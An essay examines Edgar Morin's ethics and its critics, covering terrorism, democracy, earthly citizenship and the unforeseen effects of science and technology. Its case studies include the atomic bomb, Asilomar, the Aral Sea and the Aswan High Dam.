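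### Understanding a terrorist

Terrorism is a hard test for this ethics, and Lorenzo thinks Morin fails it. Lorenzo quotes a sentence (p. 116 of the Brazilian edition) that attributes terrorist acts to "hallucinating individuals" living in the illusions of a war ideology in peacetime. He finds this paradoxically simplistic, since Morin himself warns against reduction.

Morin's sentence fits some terrorists quite well. In 1978 the Red Brigades, an Italian far-left group, ambushed the former prime minister Aldo Moro, killed his five bodyguards, held him for 55 days and shot him. They believed they were at war, though Italy was a democracy at peace. Objective understanding would add the neo-fascist bombing of a Milan bank in 1969, which killed 17 people, and the widespread fear of a coup. Subjective understanding would add that some of the group's founders saw themselves as heirs of the wartime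 partisans. This background explains where the illusion came from, which Morin's sentence does not. It does not excuse the killings, since a great many Italians shared these fears and heroes without killing anyone.

The sentence does not fit the Algerian nationalists who bombed cafés in Algiers in 1956, during a real war. Morin describes their case better when he writes that resistance may contain elements of terror, but that once terrorism becomes its essential component, "the moral degradation of the oppressor has entered the soul of the resister" (p. 82). Here he condemns the terrorist but still treats him as someone with a cause and a history. Lorenzo is right about the sentence he quotes, but that sentence does not represent Morin's whole view.

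Later events in Italy partly support Morin. Moro's daughter Agnese met former members of the Red Brigades over several years, including Franco Bonisoli, who had taken part in the ambush. She could meet them only by treating them as more than their worst act. But this happened decades after the crime and after long prison terms, so punishment had not prevented the meetings and may have made them easier.

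### Solidarity and democracy

Socio-ethics starts from a problem of modern societies. The more complex a society is, the more freedom and diversity its members have, but the more easily it breaks apart. A government could hold it together by force, but only by taking that freedom away, so Morin relies on solidarity. Laws and institutions alone cannot produce solidarity, because people have to feel it, and they also have to feel responsible for the whole to which their own small task contributes.

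In the 1999 UNESCO text, Morin places the teaching of democracy in the loop between individual and society. Citizens make a democracy by voting and arguing, and they learn to be citizens by living in one. Democracy is also dialogic, because people have to agree on the rules to disagree safely about almost everything else. Morin says that tolerating those who would destroy democracy can become suicidal when it is in danger (p. 48 of the Brazilian edition). That seems right, but he gives no test for telling when democracy is in danger, and governments that want to silence their opponents also claim that it is.

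### The nine commandments

The UNESCO text pairs the loop between individual and species with "earthly citizenship". This citizenship comes with no passport, court or vote. It consists in accepting responsibility for the Earth and for everyone on it, in addition to one's duties to a country. The Brazilian Instituto Humanitas Unisinos (2024) published an appeal in the same spirit, which quotes Montaigne's "every man is my compatriot" and presents the Earth as a homeland that includes all the others. In *Éthique*, Morin turns the idea into nine commandments (pp. 163–164 of the Brazilian edition), each of which asks people to become aware of something:

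1. All human beings share an identity, whatever their individual, cultural and linguistic differences.
2. Every person's fate, even in daily life, now depends on the fate of the planet.
3. Misunderstanding ravages human relations, so people must learn to understand distant strangers as well as those close to them.
4. Humanity is finite in the cosmos. For the first time it has to limit its material expansion, and it should develop mentally and morally instead.
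5. Human life depends on the biosphere, and the Earth is a single whole made up of physical, living and human parts.
6. The planet needs two pilots, humanity with its conscious decisions and nature with its unconscious self-organisation.
7. People owe responsibility and solidarity to all the children of the Earth.
8. They owe the same to their descendants, and so must look far ahead.
9. The Earth is a homeland, whose inhabitants have a common origin and a common fate and are lost together in an immense universe.

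The eighth commandment is hard to reconcile with the limit Morin sets on long-term prediction. But people can still avoid destroying things their descendants could not replace, which requires much less foresight than planning their descendants' lives.

### Objections and admirers

Lorenzo asks what ethical theory would oppose recognizing human diversity or deny that misunderstanding ravages human relations, which are the first and third commandments. None would. He could also have objected that the list tells people what to be aware of but hardly ever what to do. But forgiveness without repentance is controversial, and so is the fourth commandment, since most governments want more economic growth. People can also agree on a precept and still break it. Kravchenko's attackers would have said that they valued truth, and self-ethics deals with how such people fail to notice what they are doing.

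Lorenzo's more serious complaint is that Morin's dialogic takes place within one person's mind. Nobody else has to accept the outcome, and because a particular culture formed that mind, what feels like complex reflection may be local prejudice. Lorenzo would submit even Morin's cosmology and comparison of Nazism with communism to open debate.

Petraglia (2000), in *Complexidade e auto-ética*, summarises a 1998 text by Morin that offers part of an answer. It includes an "ethics of debate", which encourages argument and polemic but rules out insults, foul means and judgements from authority. Loreto Benítez finds that *Éthique* also gives the conflict of ideas a privileged place. But following rules for decent argument does not make a conclusion valid. The experiments by Eyal and her colleagues also support Lorenzo's view, because they suggest that people find out what others think by asking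 them. Still, future generations cannot join any debate. People who deceive themselves also argue in bad faith without knowing it, so Lorenzo's debates would need some of the self-examination that Morin recommends.

Lorenzo also complains that Morin analyses the human mind through European material such as psychoanalysis and nineteenth-century French literature. The example from Hugo supports this complaint. Morin does acknowledge Europe's crimes, counting slavery and the extermination of American Indians and Aboriginal Australians among the works of human barbarism (p. 199). He observes that the victims of slavery never saw their tormentors punished and have not forgotten. But non-Europeans appear in these passages as victims. Morin seldom presents them as thinkers, although he does quote the Bengali poet Rabindranath Tagore on love.

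Cortès, by contrast, found almost nothing to criticise. He was addressing Morin in person at the book's launch in December 2004, and Morin was honorary president of his network of journals. He praised the book's poetry and angry outbursts, and called it a "gospel of life" that he ranked well above the catechism of his childhood. He wanted every child on Earth to learn its closing advice to love what is fragile and perishable. His speech was a tribute and didn't try to answer objections, but it lends some support to Lorenzo's view that Morin's plan to reform the human mind resembles those of the religions.

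In Latin America, many of the book's warmest readers work in education. Loreto Benítez considers it morally obligatory reading for teachers and for students from upper secondary school onwards. Martinazzo and Grzeca (2011), in *A compreensão da ética complexa*, want schools to teach pupils to think well in Morin's sense. They cite his proposal that universities reserve about a tenth of their teaching for common questions such as ethics, rationality and the fate of humanity. In a thesis, Colorado Lanestosa sets out the basis for anthropo-ethics as a university subject. Sistherenn is also sympathetic, but asks whether education can make people more altruistic or only show them the different people they might become. He finds no direct answer in Morin's work.

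## Science, technology and their unforeseen effects

In the second part of *Éthique*, Morin calls the present separation of science, ethics and politics a major tragedy, according to González López's *Van Rensselaer Potter y Edgar Morin* (2012). The ecology of action applies especially to the work of scientists and engineers, because they give people new powers before anyone knows what those powers will do. Most of Morin's examples come from outside the book, chiefly from his June 2005 lecture.

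### Why science set values aside

Morin argues (p. 77 of the Spanish edition) that modern science began in the seventeenth century by separating knowledge from ethics. Scientists had one duty, to seek knowledge for its own sake, whatever the moral, political or religious consequences. He thinks this helped them, since science was then marginal and a church or ruler could suppress an inquiry because of where it might lead.

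In the nineteenth century science entered the universities, and in the twentieth it entered industrial firms and the state, which pay for research and use the results for their own ends. A rule that protected science when it was weak now excuses scientists from asking what their work does, even though science has become powerful. Morin had already made this argument in almost the same words in *Science avec conscience* (1990), the revised edition of a 1982 collection.

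The collection also explains how researchers lose control of the power their work creates. They manipulate things to understand them, engineers use that understanding to manipulate more, and the new instruments make further research possible. Each laboratory holds only a fragment of the resulting power, and governments and companies then combine the fragments. Citizens lose control too, because they cannot follow specialised work and leave the decisions to experts. In the interview *Entretien avec Edgar Morin*, Morin (2001) called this a growing democratic deficit. He thought that anyone willing to make an effort could discuss the ideas behind the equations. González López connects this with Morin's hope for a "cognitive democracy", in which citizens take an informed part in decisions about science.

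Morin's history is a little too neat, because scientists sought powerful patrons from the start. In 1609 Galileo presented his telescope to the Venetian authorities as a naval instrument, and they raised his salary. But the telescope did not have the power to destroy a city, and Morin's argument depends more on how much power science creates than on how pure the early scientists' motives were.

### A double conscience

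The French word *conscience* means both moral conscience and consciousness, and Morin wants scientists to have both. In the 2005 lecture he calls this a "double conscience". His 1990 preface to *Science avec conscience* explains the two meanings. The moral sense is the one Rabelais used when he wrote that science without conscience is only the ruin of the soul. The other is the ability to reflect on one's own thinking.

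Following the philosopher Edmund Husserl, Morin argues that scientific method leaves the observer out of what is observed. Scientists therefore lack a method for studying their own work, though their methods for studying everything else are excellent. Morin rejects the reassuring view, held by many scientists, that science is pure, technology can serve good or evil, and politicians are to blame for the evil. His reason is that scientists also act in politics.

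Morin's example is Einstein, who felt responsible to humanity both when he opposed military preparations and when he later urged President Roosevelt towards the atomic bomb. Morin's 1990 text wrongly calls this a thermonuclear bomb, but Einstein's letter of August 1939 concerned a fission bomb. Einstein signed it because he feared that Germany would build one first. Germany never came close, and he later regretted the letter. He acted on his conscience both times, but he could not know what his intervention would lead to.

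Morin offers researchers "no solutions", only ways forward. He says they serve at least two gods, knowledge and civic duty, and should stop pretending that the two never conflict. He also wants them to develop a science of science. He claims that no sociology of science exists, only scattered studies of laboratory life and crude theories that reduce science to ideology. This is unfair to the people who had already begun that work. Robert Merton had been studying the subject since the 1930s, and by 1982 it was a large field.

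Gosselin (2022), in *La ciencia según Edgar Morin y la desacralización de la razón*, thinks Morin's diagnosis should go further. The text translates a 1987 article, so it deals with *Science avec conscience* and the early volumes of *La Méthode*. Morin criticised "closed reason", which rejects whatever does not fit its system, and wanted to open it. Gosselin says people have made reason sacred and must first stop worshipping it. He mentions Trofim Lysenko, whose rejection of genetics became official doctrine under Stalin. In Gosselin's view, putting the ethical question to science means holding science accountable for the powers it relies on.

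This helps explain why more information may not make people question scientific authority. Gosselin is less convincing about statistics. He takes up Morin's example of weekend road deaths. Statisticians can predict the total, although each death is an accident, and Gosselin concludes that such forecasts don't help us govern ourselves. But after road deaths in France peaked in 1972, the government used figures like these to justify speed limits and compulsory seat belts. Annual deaths have since fallen by more than three quarters.

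### Fermi, Watson and Crick

In the lecture, Morin says that Enrico Fermi's work on the atom in the 1930s was purely speculative, and that a few years later Fermi went to the United States to help make the bomb. The actual history is slightly different. In Rome in 1934, Fermi bombarded uranium with neutrons and thought he had made new, heavier elements. He had in fact split uranium nuclei, but this became clear only after Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann's experiments in Berlin in December 1938. Fermi left Italy that month because its racial laws threatened his Jewish wife. He led the team that produced the first controlled chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, and the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945.

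Morin is right about Fermi's intentions, but he goes too far in calling the destructive consequences of nuclear physics "absolutely unexpected". The physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and had his patent kept secret because he feared its military use. In 1939 he asked other physicists to withhold their results, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published theirs. Szilard then drafted Einstein's letter, and in July 1945 he petitioned against using the bomb on Japan without first offering terms of surrender. The petition never reached President Truman. Szilard's story supports Morin's argument better than Fermi's does, because Szilard saw the danger early and still could not control what followed.

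James Watson and Francis Crick described the structure of DNA in 1953. Morin says that they expected no practical consequences and that biologists faced the problem of genetic manipulation barely ten years later. Biologists were discussing the control of human heredity by the early 1960s, but they could not join DNA from different organisms until 1972. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to suspend some of these experiments. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safety rules for resuming the work. Regulators later relaxed many of the rules as evidence accumulated.

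Berg's group showed moral conscience and something like strategy, which is hard to reconcile with Morin's statement that the researcher is "irresponsible by principle and trade". But the organisers limited the meeting to laboratory safety and left out biological weapons and the alteration of human beings. Specialists had decided which questions mattered, which is the democratic deficit Morin complained of.

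### Potter's bioethics

Van Rensselaer Potter, an American biochemist, introduced the word "bioethics" to English readers in 1970. He wanted a science of survival that would combine biology with human values and supply "the knowledge of how to use knowledge". González López finds this very close to Morin's project, although Potter and Morin did not know each other's work. Morin mentions bioethics only in passing and uses the word to mean medical ethics. Potter complained that medical ethicists had taken over his word and narrowed its meaning.

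Potter and Morin both discuss whether to preserve life at any cost or to consider its quality. Potter leans towards favouring a meaningful life, judging case by case. Morin says that bioethics must work with provisional compromises because a final verdict would be arbitrary (p. 83 of the Spanish edition). González López argues that Morin gives Potter's bioethics a firmer basis because, in Morin's theory, all knowledge depends on a context and a knower, so facts and values have a common root.

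Potter also offers Morin a way to compare policies, because he thinks people with different moral beliefs can agree on wanting the human species to survive. Survival alone is a dangerous standard, though, because it could justify a great deal of coercion. Potter's *Global Bioethics* (1988) has a chapter on controlling human fertility.

Morin sets a limit to such coercion in the second volume of *La Méthode*. There, as Amo Usanos (2017) explains in *Aspectos epistemológicos de la relación entre Bioética y ecología*, Morin argues that people must protect individual autonomy because they can now manipulate human genes and brains. He also calls humanity the "hyperparasite" of the living world and says that humans threaten their own survival by damaging what they live on. Morin describes all living things in the same terms, then asks for "a minimum of vital anthropocentrism", a step Amo Usanos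 finds somewhat forced. Morin could reply that only humans can take responsibility for life. That would give them more duties than other species, but he would still need a reason to put their interests first.

### Diverted rivers and the Aswan High Dam

Morin says in the lecture that the Soviet government diverted rivers in Siberia and that the bad effects outweighed the good. The government never carried out the main scheme, to send water from the Ob and the Irtysh south to Central Asia. Scientists and writers campaigned against it, and the leadership cancelled it in August 1986. Morin was probably thinking of two Central Asian rivers, the Amu Darya and the Syr Darya. From about 1960, Soviet planners took more and more water from them to grow cotton. The Aral Sea, which these rivers fed, had lost about three quarters of its area by the time he spoke.

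Even this is an imperfect example of an action that escapes its authors, because the planners expected the sea to shrink and thought the cotton was worth the loss. They gave much less thought to the salty, polluted dust that blew off the dry seabed. The cancelled scheme illustrates another of Morin's ideas. He writes in *Science avec conscience* that if the Trojans had listened to Cassandra, her predictions would have been false because her warning was right. The Soviet leaders did listen, so nobody can check whether the critics' predictions were correct.

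Morin's most detailed example is the Aswan High Dam. Egypt built it between 1960 and 1970, with Soviet money and engineers, to control the Nile's floods, store water against drought and generate electricity. It did all three. In the 1970s the dam supplied about half of Egypt's electricity, and farmers could irrigate all year and grow more than one crop. When drought contributed to famine in Ethiopia and Sudan in the 1980s, Egypt relied on stored water, although by 1988 the reservoir was so low that the turbines were close to stopping.

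But Morin says that the dam held back the silt that fertilised the valley, and that farmers therefore left their fields for cities such as Cairo, which became overcrowded. He adds that the dam also held back fish that people used to eat, and that accumulating silt is weakening the dam.

Morin is right that the Aswan High Dam traps nearly all the Nile's silt, though most of it used to flow out to sea and only about a tenth settled on the land. Farmers replaced the lost nutrients with fertiliser, which they had to buy, and harvests rose. The loss of silt has done more harm on the coast, where the sea is eroding parts of the delta that the river no longer rebuilds. Year-round irrigation also raised the water table, and salt built up in badly drained fields.

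The sardine catch off the delta fell from about 18,000 tonnes in 1962 to under 1,000 by the end of the decade, mainly because the flood no longer carried nutrients into the Mediterranean. The catch recovered from the 1980s, probably because fertiliser and sewage were by then supplying nutrients to the coastal waters. Meanwhile, a new fishery had developed in the reservoir.

Morin's account of migration is weaker. Cairo was growing fast before the Aswan High Dam was built, and population growth, scarce land and city jobs explain most of the migration. The reservoir did force out about 100,000 Nubians in Egypt and Sudan, whom he does not mention. His claim about the dam's structure is also doubtful, because the engineers set aside enough of the reservoir to hold several centuries of silt, and most of the silt settles far upstream of the dam.

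Morin says this does not mean Egypt was wrong to build the dam, and given the benefits, that seems right. But he also says that all decisions taken in a "techno-economic context" are likely to have disastrous consequences, and one dam that helped most Egyptians is not enough evidence for that. He makes the point more carefully with another example from the lecture, an immune system that correctly attacks a transplanted heart as a foreign body and kills the patient. Similarly, engineers can be right about a river and miss what their solution does to the people who depend on it.

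### What a wager would have required at Aswan

Morin's ideas of wager and strategy can be applied to the Egyptian planners' decision, though he does not say what they should have done. To treat the dam as a wager, they would have had to say which value they were betting on. Secure food and water for a growing population was a good reason to build, and a better one than national prestige, which had become hard to separate from the project after the United States withdrew its offer of funding in 1956 and President Nasser nationalised the Suez Canal. The planners would also have had to admit who would lose, and to negotiate with the Nubians before moving them.

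Strategy would have required measuring fish catches, groundwater and the coastline before the engineers closed the river, to detect trouble early. It would also have required funding drainage alongside irrigation. Egypt began its large drainage programme only around 1970, with a World Bank loan, when waterlogging was already a problem.

The planners had alternatives that would have been easier to correct. The older dam at Aswan, finished in 1902, had sluices that let the muddy flood pass through, but it could not store enough water for a run of dry years. Another plan, to use lakes and reservoirs further up the Nile, would have left other governments in control of Egypt's water supply. So someone who followed Morin might well have chosen the High Dam too, while spending more at the start on drainage, monitoring and the people it displaced.

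### Digital technology

The Aswan Dam had identifiable planners, but digital networks have come out of millions of separate decisions, so nobody can place a single wager on them. Morin was already worried about computers in *Science avec conscience*, where he feared that knowledge would go into data banks for the state to use and that people would stop thinking about it. He also warned that the state could hold a complete file on every individual.

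He was more relaxed about artificial intelligence, which he mentioned briefly in a discussion added in 1990. He thought many researchers in the field wanted to understand intelligence as well as build something useful. He said some of them had illusions about explaining the mind, but that comparing brains with computers would still teach people a good deal about human thought.

Moraes wrote *Novos desafios éticos em um mundo complexo, plural e digital* (2013) soon after Brazilians learned that American intelligence had been reading their emails. She asks whether national security can justify this, a question close to Morin's old fear. She also worries that access to information is unequal, and that people together produce far more of it than any one person can turn into knowledge. She uses the ecology of action only once, citing the UNESCO text. She says that because other factors can change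 an action's result, the result is not always what matters most, and people should look at the motives behind the action. This rather reverses Morin's emphasis, because he uses the principle to show that good motives are not enough.

Moraes's opening example fits the principle better. In 2013, protests against bus fares spread across Brazil through social networks and grew into a general revolt against corruption and poor public services. She welcomed them as signs of a new ethical awareness among the young, but said nobody could yet foresee their effects. By 2015 huge crowds, again organised largely online, were demanding the removal of President Dilma Rousseff, which the left-wing activists who called the first fare protests in São Paulo had not sought. The Senate removed Rousseff in 2016.

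### Four engines and Lorenzo's charge

Near the end of the lecture, Morin describes the Earth as a spaceship pulled by four engines "without any control": science, technology, the economy and the search for profit. The engines drive one another. Companies pay for research that promises profit, and the resulting technology changes the economy in which they compete.

"Without any control" is an exaggeration, as the case of chlorofluorocarbons shows. Manufacturers introduced these gases in the 1930s as safe refrigerants. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that they could destroy the ozone layer, and in 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to limit them. Governments tightened the treaty several times as the evidence grew, which is what Morin calls strategy. Control was easier because only a few companies made the gases and they could sell substitutes. Carbon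 dioxide has been much harder to control because so much of the economy depends on burning fuel.

Lorenzo complains that Morin wants to transform ethics by reforming the human mind and seems to ignore the political and social processes involved. In particular, he thinks Morin neglects "economic-instrumental rationality", the habit of seeking the most efficient means to an end without questioning the end, and its influence on daily life and on how Western minds develop. This criticism is wrong about Morin's diagnosis, because two of the four engines are economic and *Science avec conscience* describes how capital and the state direct research.

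The complaint is much stronger against Morin's remedies, most of which are educational. In the lecture he proposes "institutes of fundamental culture", open to everyone from students to trade unionists and entrepreneurs, which would teach the sources of error, the limits of science and how to face uncertainty. The Montreal Protocol, by contrast, changed what chemical companies could sell without requiring their executives to think differently. Morin recognized part of this difficulty in the 2001 interview, where he asked how anyone could reform education if minds had not already been reformed, and answered that the change had to begin in the margins. A French education minister had invited him to help reform what secondary schools taught, but the ministry did not apply his proposals.

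Morin has a theory of how a marginal reform could spread. He says in the lecture that great changes begin as deviations, as Christianity did within Judaism and modern science did in the seventeenth century. If nobody suppresses a deviation, it can grow and transform everything around it. But by his own account, companies and governments took up science because it was useful to them, which suggests why some deviations spread better than others. They have less to gain from a way of thinking that would require them to limit their own power.

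Morin's ideas had unusually strong support at his own research organisation, the CNRS. d'Iribarne (2008), in *L'influence de la pensée d'Edgar Morin sur la gestion du CNRS*, recalls that François Kourilsky, the CNRS's director general from 1989 to 1994, drew on them to make research more interdisciplinary. Kourilsky had Morin open a plenary meeting of its national committee in February 1990, and he tried to change structures and procedures as well as people's thinking. According to d'Iribarne, the policy survived in official language after the first change of government but broke down in practice.

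D'Iribarne, who ran the humanities and social sciences department under Kourilsky, blames the failure on how subversive Morin's thought was. He gives few details, and he was defending his own record. Still, his account supports Lorenzo on politics, though not on economics, because the reform depended on who was in power. One of the serious complaints against d'Iribarne was that he had run his department like "an interdisciplinary programme".
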